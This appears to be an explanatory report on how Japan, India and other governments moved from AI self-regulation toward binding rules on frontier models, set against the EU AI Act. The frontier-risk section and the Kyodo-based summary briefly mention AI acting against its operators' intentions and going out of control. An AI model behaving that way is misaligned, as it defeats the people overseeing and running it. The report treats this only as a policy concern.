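# How India, Japan, Singapore, the UAE and Brazil have framed AI self-regulation, and why

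## What self-regulation means and where the five governments stand

AI self-regulation means that the companies that build or use artificial intelligence set and follow their own rules, with or without government encouragement. The rules usually cover matters such as testing before release, labels on AI-generated content and the handling of complaints. Between 2019 and 2025, most governments outside the United States, Europe and China that wrote AI policy relied on self-regulation and added guidelines that no court could enforce. India, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) took this approach. Brazil's Senate instead passed a bill with binding duties in December 2024, but the bill has since stalled in the lower house. In 2026, the Japanese and Indian governments turned toward binding rules.

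### Who writes the rule, who checks it, what follows a breach

AI rules differ in who writes them, who checks that companies follow them, and what happens to companies that don't. Classifying rules by these three features is more precise than calling them voluntary or mandatory, as people often do in debates about AI regulation.

Self-regulation is a loose form of regulation in which a company or its trade association writes the rules and the company's own staff check that it follows them. If the company breaks the rules, it may face bad press, lost customers or angry employees, but no official can punish it for doing so.

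Soft law consists of official principles, guidelines or codes that are not legally enforceable on their own. A ministry writes the text, but companies mostly check their own compliance. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie, writing about Japan, say soft law relies on voluntary compliance, social norms and concern for reputation instead of legal penalties.

Under co-regulation, companies write or apply the detailed rules, and a public body approves them and can step in. Binding law is the strictest approach. Statutes or regulations impose duties, regulators and courts check compliance, and breaches can lead to orders, fines or other sanctions.

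An instrument's title is a poor guide to its place on this scale. Japan's parliament passed an AI statute in 2025, but it contains no penalties, so on the third question it is much closer to a guideline than to a food safety law. A guideline can also be compulsory in some cases. Baker McKenzie gives the example of a Japanese agriculture ministry guideline on contracts for AI and farm data. It is generally voluntary, but when farmers buy smart farming equipment with a government subsidy, their service contracts must comply with it.

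Sanctions also vary in severity. The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. In India, an online platform that breaks the rules on AI-generated media risks losing its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. In November 2026, a Japanese government working group proposed milder penalties, which it called "indirect", as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Companies would have a legal duty to take safety measures, but the state would penalise them only if they defied an official demand for a report or an order to act.

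Regulatory sandboxes are common but hard to place on the scale. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a product may run under relaxed rules for a set time. It depends on binding law, since there must be rules to relax, yet companies usually welcome it. The UAE has had interim licences of roughly this kind since 2018, and each EU country should have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027.

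### One chatbot under four kinds of rule

Orrin, an invented company, has trained a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to generate text) and wants to release a chatbot to the public. Its safety team wants four weeks to test whether the chatbot will help users write malicious software, but its sales team wants to launch on Monday.

Under self-regulation, this is an internal dispute. Orrin has published a policy that promises such tests, but the chief executive can cut them to two days or rewrite the policy on Sunday night. Outsiders find out if an employee tells them or if somebody gets the chatbot to produce working malware.

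Suppose instead that the government has issued soft law, a guideline that recommends testing and a public summary of the results. Orrin may legally ignore it. But a city government that wants to buy the chatbot could have copied the guideline into its tender documents, in which case Orrin must run the tests or lose the contract. Officials can also ask Orrin what it did, though it might not answer. The Japanese working group noted that some companies had not cooperated with an inquiry under the 2025 statute.

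Under co-regulation, Orrin and its competitors would draft a testing code together, and a regulator would approve it, perhaps after sending it back for changes. An auditor would then check Orrin's results against the code. Orrin would know the code well because it helped write it, and would probably find it workable. But if Orrin left the scheme, or the code missed an obvious kind of attack, the regulator could impose its own rule.

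Binding law takes the decision away from the sales team, at least on paper. A statute requires Orrin to test the chatbot before launch and report any serious incident within a fixed number of days. The regulator can demand the test records, fine Orrin and order it to withdraw the chatbot. How much this changes Orrin's behaviour depends on the size of the fine and on whether the regulator has staff who can judge the quality of the tests.

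Data protection, consumer protection and criminal laws apply to AI companies in each of these cases, as they do to other businesses. A country that leaves AI to self-regulation has therefore declined to add duties specific to AI, but it has not exempted AI companies from the law. India's government relied heavily on existing laws of this kind before 2026.

It also matters which company the rule applies to. If a bank puts Orrin's chatbot on its website, Orrin is the developer, which built the model, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. The bank can check how the chatbot treats its customers but can do little about what the model learned in training. For this reason the Japanese working group wanted the upstream provider to carry the safety duties, and urged caution about imposing the same duties on firms that only build someone else's model into their own services.

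### Frontier models and frontier risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program or explaining a drug interaction. A model can stop being a frontier model without being altered, because better ones appear.

Lawmakers need a firmer test that companies can apply to themselves in advance, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. A comparison that officials prepared for the Japanese working group gives the two best-known thresholds, 日本時事新聞 reported. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Laws in California and some other US states start at 10^26, ten times higher. Developers can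 count operations fairly easily, but engineers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed number gradually stops identifying the models it was meant to cover. The Japanese working group has not set a number. It proposed to cover models able to play a central part in causing serious harm, and to consider leaving out specialised services whose design keeps the danger small.

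Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause, chiefly major cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. The working group similarly lists cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disorder in society. Unexpected behaviour is a broader category than loss of control, since an ordinary malfunction in a payment system might qualify.

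Most AI rules in the world deal with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than with self-regulation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use. Such software could unfairly reject women or older applicants, for instance. A sensible rule makes the employer or the vendor test for bias, keep records and let a person review the decision. The rule applies because the software is used in hiring, and it protects the applicants.

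The CV-sorter might run on a frontier model that can also help an intruder break into a hospital's network. The employer could comply fully with the hiring rule without discovering this, because a bias test on CVs would not reveal it. Some of the danger may even arise before there is a product, if thieves copy the model from the developer's servers. Meanwhile, a small program that ranks CVs by keyword can be badly biased but pose no frontier risk. A rule based on how a system is used would cover the small program but miss the frontier model's other abilities. To address frontier risk, a rule has to apply to the model and the company that built it.

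### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule, and it is the nearest thing to a common reference point in AI law. It is a horizontal law, meaning that it covers AI in all sectors, and it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking carry heavy duties, a third group carries transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models according to their capabilities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. A ban on apps that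 generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that give companies a recognised way to comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard.

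So in December 2026 the EU's rules on the largest models are in force and its rules on CV-sorting software are not.

All five governments borrow from the EU's AI Act, set their own approach apart from it, or do both. Brazil's bill is the clearest case of borrowing. *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the bill as drawing on the EU model while stressing Brazil's technological sovereignty. The Japanese working group judged a single cross-sector law on AI risk inappropriate and wants existing statutes and guidelines to keep handling most problems. Yet it cited the EU's duties on AI companies among its reasons for imposing binding rules on the providers of the most capable models.

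### The five governments in December 2026

"Non-Western", a label that writers on AI policy often give countries like these, describes the five only loosely. Japan belongs to the G7 and is a treaty ally of the United States, and many Brazilians consider their country Western. Income per head in Singapore is roughly thirty times India's. India and Singapore inherited English common law, Japan and Brazil have civil codes on continental European lines, and the UAE combines codes of that type with Islamic law and, in its financial free zones, common law. India, Japan and Brazil are democracies in which governments regularly lose elections or their majorities. One party has governed Singapore since before its independence, and the UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. In all five, however, citizens and companies mostly use frontier models that American or Chinese firms built, which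 is the similarity that matters for this comparison.

Japan and India are moving fastest. Japan's AI law came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined amendments that would require providers of advanced AI services to guard against cyberattacks. The panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finalise the bill early and send it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

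In July, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further on 23 October, telling a conference that AI's risks now warrant a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). Months earlier, his government had held that India did not need a cross-sector law at that stage. Vaishnaw had promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

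The UAE has no dedicated AI law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* describes several bodies that share oversight, and the government added a federal AI authority to them in 2026.

| Government | Main instrument | Binding? | Responsible body | Pending change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025), with the AI Guidelines for Business | The Act is a statute without penalties; the guidelines are soft law | AI Strategy Headquarters and Cabinet Office | Amendment with duties and indirect penalties for providers of highly capable models; not yet before the Diet |
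| India | AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | No, but separate rules on AI-generated media have bound online platforms since February 2026 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) | Consultation paper on AI regulation, overdue since November |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Frameworks | No, though narrow statutes bind in areas such as elections | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | No horizontal AI bill |
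| UAE | National AI strategy and AI charter (June 2024) | No | Federal AI authority (2026), alongside an AI minister and advisory councils | No dedicated AI statute announced |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Would be binding, but is not law; general statutes such as the data protection law apply | None for AI yet; the Senate's text gives coordination to the data protection authority | Vote in the Chamber of Deputies, where the bill has stalled |

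## Japan: promotion and guidance first, then penalties for the most capable models

Until the autumn of 2026, the Japanese government held that guidelines and existing laws would handle AI's risks better than new binding rules. It argued this most fully in an expert study group's interim report, dated 4 February 2025, which preceded the AI Promotion Act. The group had met seven times since July 2024, heard from 15 researchers, companies and other parties, and taken public comments.

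### The case for soft law

The argument began with Japan's weak position. In its summary of the report, Japan's Cabinet Office said the country seemed to be behind others in developing and using AI, and that many people were uneasy about it. According to the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, about 9% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. The study group wanted AI to become more transparent, more trustworthy and more widely used. On this view, some state involvement could speed up adoption, but duties heavy enough to discourage companies would slow it further.

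The group also thought that existing law covered most of the harms. Japan has many laws that each govern one industry, such as banking, and the group proposed using them to regulate AI in essential services. Elsewhere, it relied mainly on guidelines in line with international principles. It recommended that the state respect companies' own initiative and regulate by law only the problems that companies were unlikely to solve voluntarily, a condition that became important in 2026.

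Speed was another consideration. A government bill has to get through a ministry, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau (which vets bills) and both houses of the Diet, and the models it describes may be out of date by then. The economy and communications ministries can revise their AI Guidelines for Business as soon as they agree on the text. They published the guidelines in April 2024 and have revised them about once a year since, most recently as version 1.2 in March 2026.

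This approach depends on companies following official advice, and Japanese officials had reason to expect that they would. Ministries have long steered firms through administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), meaning requests, advice and recommendations without legal force. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials from treating a firm unfavorably for declining. Firms have usually complied anyway, often because the ministry controlled something else they needed. In 1965, Sumitomo Metal refused the trade ministry's request to cut steel production, but gave in after the ministry threatened to restrict its coking coal imports. Such open threats are harder to make now, but a bank or telephone company that expects to deal with the same officials for decades still has good reason to comply.

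### The 2024 proposal that the government dropped

A year before the study group reported, people close to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP, or 自民党) had proposed much stricter rules. In February 2024, four lawyers and a professor attached to the party's AI project team drafted *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024), a plan for legal governance of "responsible AI". Under the plan, the state would designate the developers of the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on. Those developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities and report to the government, and could face penalties if they did not comply.

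They relied heavily on what other governments were doing, arguing that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal regulation of frontier models and that Japan had to decide whether to do the same. They noted a weakness in the American example: President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound federal agencies but did not itself set duties or penalties for private companies.

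The party soon softened its line. In 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), a white paper published that April with the slogan of becoming the world's most AI-friendly country, the project team proposed to start with voluntary action and add soft law, with only the minimum necessary binding law. The study group then moved further from the February plan. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasted the group's report with two Japanese reports from the first half of 2024 and described Japan as "hitting the brakes" on regulation.

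President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the study group reported, removing one of the foreign precedents. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train, which encouraged the hope that a country with less computing power could still compete. These events may have given a government already worried about Japan's lag less reason to regulate early, but this is an inference from the timing, and the LDP had changed its tone before either event.

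### An Act without penalties

The government still wanted a statute, but of a different kind. In January 2025 Japan's Cabinet Office prepared a paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that explained the proposal article by article and included a chapter on why AI needed its own law. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May.

The Act is short, with 28 articles and two supplementary provisions, and much of it organises the government. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and it requires the government to adopt a Basic Plan for AI. It also sets out responsibilities for the state, local authorities, research institutions, companies and citizens. Japan's Cabinet Office said in a November 2025 overview that the aim was a legal system that would serve as a model for the world and make Japan the easiest country in which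 to develop and use AI.

Two articles of Japan's AI law matter most to companies, and 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) describes both in detail. Article 16 directs the state to gather information on AI research and use, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and use what it learns to give companies "guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures". Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with official policy.

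The Act writes administrative guidance into statute. It imposes a duty to cooperate, but it contains no fines and no power to issue orders to enforce that duty. It also does not ban any use of AI, require a licence or sort systems by risk. It requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take further measures if necessary. The study group had also advised the government to keep studying legal rules for future risks.

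The AI Guidelines for Business describe good conduct for companies that develop AI, build it into services or use it. They merge three older sets of guidelines and cover topics including safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Each company decides which parts apply to it and how to meet them. Officials promote the guidelines by explaining them to industry. Ogura (2024) of the communications ministry, for example, explained them at a cloud computing conference in September 2024, in a presentation entitled *安全・安心なＡＩ利活用環境整備について*.

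The Basic Plan followed in December 2025. It puts innovation first, though the government promised to pursue risk management alongside it. The government presented AI as a core part of its investment strategy and as a way to limit the "digital deficit", the amount by which Japan's payments for foreign digital services exceed its earnings from selling its own abroad. According to an April 2026 Cabinet Office paper, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the responsible minister on 19 December to expand the plan by the following summer, with investment targets, reforms of existing rules, training and a data strategy.

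The revision also addressed risk. In its June 2026 draft, the government pointed to the growing danger of cyberattacks that exploit AI, but the remedy it proposed was closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, as Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported. The government had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The draft came only about six months after the original plan.

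### Why officials went back to binding rules

By October the government was considering binding rules. It set up a working group under its AI strategy panel to review the legal framework, citing growing concern that highly capable AI could gravely endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behavior. The legal scholar George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the seven-member group, which includes an AI company's chief executive and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Three members, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, co-wrote the 2024 draft that the government had passed over.

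At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the group that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. The minutes do not name the members who spoke next, but they record several complaints about the 2025 Act, which 日本時事新聞 summarised. Members said that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases and not in others, so it might be time to make some disclosures compulsory. They also said that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been harmed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for a report when there is only a risk of harm. Finally, they said that sector-specific laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

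The first of these does the most damage to the earlier argument. The study group had reserved legal regulation for problems that companies would not solve voluntarily, and by 18 November the working group could point to companies, which it did not name, that had declined to cooperate with an official inquiry. If they were foreign developers, the history of administrative guidance offers a plausible explanation. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may need no Japanese licence, subsidy or import quota, so officials have little to offer it or withhold from it. If they were Japanese firms, administrative guidance is weaker than officials believed.

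Other members urged restraint. One warned against using AI legislation to address every risk, since data protection law and industry-specific laws could deal with many of them. Another pointed out that companies become timid if they can't tell whether a rule applies to them. Another concern was that duties Japan could not enforce abroad would fall only on Japanese firms.

### The drafts of November 2026

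The working group's secretariat presented its first draft on 11 November. The officials divided AI into systems above a certain level of capability and all others, and divided risks into a specified group and all others. They saw a strong need for binding law in only one of the four resulting combinations, the specified risks of highly capable AI, and left the other three to existing laws and guidelines.

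The officials then separated companies that provide AI as a service from people who use it. Criminal law and the trade statutes already cover many users, but they found no existing law that covered providers in this respect, so they gave providers priority. The draft required providers to take safety measures and report to the state. It also allowed the government to recommend improvements and issue orders, with penalties for anyone who disobeyed an order.

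The outline of 18 November gave some of the details. The specified risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism; and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disorder. To be covered, an AI service must be capable enough to play a central part in such harm and must have a certain amount of use in Japan. The working group reasoned that a Japanese law should deal with harm in Japan, and that a company can check its own Japanese usage to work out whether it has a legal duty. The group thought the law should "naturally" also cover foreign providers whose services pass both tests.

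On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the draft bill itself. The main points of the three versions compare as follows.

| | 11 November | 18 November | 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of AI above a capability level still to be set | Providers of AI that could play a central part in serious harm and that has a certain amount of use in Japan | Providers of advanced AI services |
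| Duties | Safety measures against specified risks; reports to the state | Safety measures; reports of serious harm; answers to official requests for information | Measures against cyberattacks; reports of serious incidents |
| State powers | Recommend, then order | Recommend, then order; a larger role for Japan's AI safety institute | Recommend, then order |
| Penalties | For disobeying an order | For breaching the reporting duty or disobeying an order | For disobeying an order |

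The last column follows the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, which mentions no misuse other than cyberattacks. The amendment's scope was probably wider, since IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news agency Kyodo, described it as a response to threats such as AI going out of control.

Suppose that Orrin, the invented chatbot company from the previous section, is based in California and has many users in Japan. It skips its malware tests, and criminals then use the chatbot to break into a Japanese hospital's network. Orrin has probably breached its duty to take safety measures by skipping the tests, but it can't be penalised for that alone. It must report the incident, and officials can ask it for more information. It can be penalised if it doesn't answer. If it answers, officials may recommend stronger filters, and may order Orrin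 to install them if it doesn't follow the recommendation. Orrin faces a penalty for the way it runs the chatbot only if it disobeys that order.

A drawback of this design is that the first serious incident goes unpunished, however careless the company was. Some members had raised tougher options at the first meeting, including emergency orders and penalties for the conduct itself. The working group decided against direct penalties. It thought that regulating the development or use of AI in itself would be inappropriate, and that Japan had no need to change its basic policy of promotion. But it called it indispensable that, when serious harm happens or looks likely, the government can quickly get the facts from the company and decide what to do.

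On 18 November it was still unclear whether companies could be penalized for ignoring a recommendation, which would in practice make the recommendation an order. The working group's list of provisions included penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order, but its explanation of "indirect" penalties also mentioned companies that ignore a recommendation. In Jiji's account of the later version, the penalties apply to orders.

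Companies influenced the text, or at least agreed with much of it. The working group heard from six on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google. 日本時事新聞 compared the written submissions the Cabinet Office published. Anthropic argued that voluntary efforts by AI developers were insufficient and supported clear rules only for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations, so that a developer could test and report once. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose any duties before release. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, asked for limits on the trade secrets firms must hand over and for rules that apply equally to services run from abroad.

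The working group took up several of these points, promising to align the rules with those of other countries, protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate reports. Anthropic's support is understandable, since the company already has to satisfy similar laws in California and the EU, and a matching Japanese law would add relatively little work. The same duties would be new to a smaller developer without those obligations.

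The 18 November outline left the capability threshold open. One member had wanted it to rest on measured abilities as well as computation. The outline also left a gap on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Members had asked what to do when nobody knows who developed such a model. In that case, there would be no known developer to receive the successive requests, recommendations and orders.

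### The reported fines and prison terms

The reported penalty figures are unconfirmed. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also described on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and a power to name companies publicly if they ignore recommendations or orders. Jiji's report on the same outline gave no amounts, and nine days earlier the working group had left both the type and the maximum of the penalties undecided.

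They are plausible, though. Japan's personal data law uses the same sequence of recommendation, order and penalty. Under a 2020 amendment to it, a company that disobeys the privacy regulator's order faces a fine of up to ¥100 million, and a responsible individual faces up to a year in prison. Officials drafting an AI amendment quickly could easily have copied that law, or a reporter could have picked up figures that officials gave only as an example.

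If the ¥100 million figure is right, the fine alone would hardly trouble the largest developers. It is below the $1 million maximum that the Cabinet Office's comparison lists for California and similar state laws, and far below the EU's ceiling. The prison term and the public naming would probably matter more. The prison term would give a Japanese manager at a foreign company's Tokyo office a personal reason to make sure that headquarters answers official letters, and a supplier publicly rebuked by the government could lose contracts with Japanese banks and ministries. The amendment would still depend partly on reputation, as administrative guidance does.

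### Removing obstacles to AI use at the same time

While some officials drafted penalties, others worked to loosen the rules on AI use. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reported that on 10 July 2026 the upper house completed the passage of a law that eases restrictions on using personal data to develop AI and strengthens safeguards against misuse. A new council on AI and digital reform first met on 22 October. 日本時事新聞 reported that an expert panel on the same subject followed on 24 November at the Digital Agency, the ministry for digital government. The panel must answer how much of the work that the law reserves for licensed professionals AI may do, and who is liable when an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, makes a contract. The main example was an agent that places an order above its owner's budget.

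The scale of the exercise became clearer in early December. According to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026), the government intends to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and rules so that people and organisations can use AI more widely.

There is a good case for treating the penalties and the loosening as one policy. The working group kept promotion as the basic aim and confined binding rules to a few providers and a few catastrophic risks, while the reformers are mostly concerned with ordinary uses of AI downstream. Hospitals and tax offices need fewer restrictions of their own if they can rely on a few well-supervised models, and a government that wants them to use AI has more reason to supervise those models. The LDP had already laid the groundwork for this argument in May, when its white paper *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026)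 called for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". Shiozaki made a similar point to the working group in October.

The two efforts make different assumptions about existing law. The working group could keep its proposal narrow because it expected existing statutes and guidelines to deal with everything else, but some of those statutes are now under review. For example, a rule that only a licensed accountant may prepare a certain kind of tax return would protect the client, who could complain to a professional body or sue someone who carries insurance. If the government let an AI system prepare the return, the client would lose those protections unless the government wrote new ones. The amendment would not fill the gap, because a wrong tax return is not a cyberattack or terrorism and hardly amounts to serious disorder in society. How much protection Japanese clients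 keep depends on the answer to the panel's question about liability.

The government also doesn't seem to have one body in charge of both. The Cabinet Office runs the working group, and the Digital Agency hosts the reform panel. At the October meeting of the reform council, experts asked the government to make clear who directs AI regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026). The prime minister and the AI Strategy Headquarters could settle conflicts between the two, and one minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, holds both the digital and the AI strategy portfolios. The two efforts share an aim, but for now officials are drafting them separately.

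The reform panel is due to set out its basic principles by the end of December 2026, and the government planned to publish its overall plan for the legal framework in the same period, according to a November IT之家 report citing Kyodo. Faisal expects the amendment to reach the Diet in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January.

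## India: existing laws and technical tools first, then the case for a new law

India, unlike Japan, has no AI statute, and its government argued through 2024 and 2025 that it didn't need one. Officials have been preparing one since July 2026 but have not published a draft. The earlier reasons for waiting still matter because ministers have withdrawn few of them.

The fullest version of those reasons comes from a committee that the IT ministry, MeitY, appointed in July 2025 under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from India's need to grow. The committee expected wide use of AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and pointed to voice-based and multilingual tools already used in farming, health care and education. India had a young AI industry and regulators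 short of capacity, so the committee wanted evidence of harm from AI in India before the state imposed heavy rules.

The committee also argued that existing statutes could deal with many of the risks if the regulators for banking, telecoms, medicine and other sectors enforced them. India would regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Where a statute was hard to enforce, engineers could build part of the rule into the software, which Indian officials call a techno-legal approach.

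The economic argument is strong against a European-style law covering all sectors, which would impose paperwork on lenders and clinics that merely use AI. It is much weaker against a law covering only a handful of the largest developers, which would cost an Indian start-up nothing. The committee objected to "a separate law to regulate AI" without distinguishing between these two kinds of law, a distinction the Japanese working group made a year later.

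### The permission rule that lasted two weeks

MeitY had already tried a much stricter approach. In April 2023 it told parliament it was not considering an AI law, but on 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory asking online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. A week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, had said the answer broke India's IT rules.

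Start-up founders and investors objected at once. Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept a request to label unreliable models. Inc42's *India’s AI Regulations Won’t Deter Innovation* attributes the withdrawal to industry criticism, and *India's foray into regulating AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the second advisory eased fears of over-regulation.

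The drafting alone gave the critics a good case. The ministry had not said how much testing was enough, had no staff to judge a developer's tests, and could not point to a clear power to license software in the Information Technology Act (the IT Act, the main statute on online services). But the ministry had noticed a real gap, because a developer could release any model in India without telling anyone what tests it had run. That was still true after 15 March. The episode probably influenced the committee, which later told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary.

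Inc42 reported that Chandrasekhar had also promised a draft regulatory framework by July 2024. He lost his race for a lower house seat in June, and no draft had appeared by the end of July.

### The Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY published a draft report on AI governance on 6 January 2025, written by a subcommittee of a government advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser. The ministry extended the deadline for comments by a month, to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2025), and received more than 2,500 submissions. RegHorizon (2025), a policy consultancy, objected in its submission that the draft borrowed standards from the Global North and could over-regulate some uses of AI while under-regulating others. It also feared that a proposed technical secretariat under MeitY's supervision would favour projects run by the government or large technology companies.

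The final committee partly addressed the complaint about borrowed standards by asking for a risk framework specific to India, but it did less about capture. Its eleven members included ministry officials, a partner in a commercial law firm and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a software industry think tank that promotes techno-legal regulation. Another member, Amlan Mohanty, had co-written *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), which examined the views of government, industry and civil society. None of the eleven was listed as belonging to a civil liberties group or a trade union.

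The committee published its Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They rest on seven principles, which it called sutras and adapted from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Six of these could appear in almost any government's AI principles. "Innovation over restraint" is different because it ranks two aims. All else being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", so an official who wants to restrict a system has to justify the restriction.

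The committee proposed a small permanent body, the AI Governance Group, where ministries and regulators would coordinate policy, and suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as its chair. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and India's AI safety institute would run tests and draft standards. The power to fine companies would stay with sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank for lenders, and none of the three bodies would have it.

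For everything beyond existing law, the committee relied on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. Its main reasons were that these measures can change quickly as risks change and that they produce evidence about which safeguards work, which the government can later use to write binding rules. The committee expected some of the voluntary measures to become mandatory minimum requirements as the industry matured.

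To encourage companies to take part, the committee suggested access to regulatory sandboxes, government certificates, technical help, and venture capital for firms that take safety seriously. It also wanted a national database where companies could report AI incidents without penalty. This makes sense if the aim is to learn from incidents, and airlines and hospitals have long run confidential reporting schemes for the same reason. But even without a penalty, a company has little to gain from reporting a serious incident if its customers might find out.

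The proposals on liability are similarly lenient. Liability would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it took. The committee noted the Reserve Bank report's call for tolerance towards first-time errors, but added that the rule of law came first.

The committee sorted its proposals into short-, medium- and long-term actions, with amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws for emerging risks in the long term. At the launch, Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, said India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation" (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025, *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*).

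### How far existing law reaches

The committee attached a list of harms and the statutes that might apply, so readers can check the claim that existing law covers most harms. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how well the main statutes fit.

| Harm | Statutes the committee listed | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advertising for an AI service | Consumer Protection Act 2019 | Good: a consumer authority can penalise the advertiser |
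| Impersonation by deepfake | IT Act 2000; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023 (the penal code) | Clear offences, but police must first find the culprit |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023; IT Act | The 2023 Act was not yet in force |
| Copyrighted work in AI output | Copyright Act 1957 | Unsettled until the courts decide |
| Bias in AI recruitment tools | Acts on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste atrocities | Partial: none of them covers religion |

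The last row is the weakest. India has no general statute against discrimination by private employers. If a company's CV-sorting software marked down applicants with Muslim names, nothing on the committee's list would clearly make this illegal. The applicants' only protection might be a bias test, which the committee would leave to the company.

The committee acknowledged that the 2023 data protection Act still lacked detailed rules. MeitY issued them later that November but gave companies up to 18 months to meet the main duties, so the Guidelines relied on protections that most Indians did not yet have.

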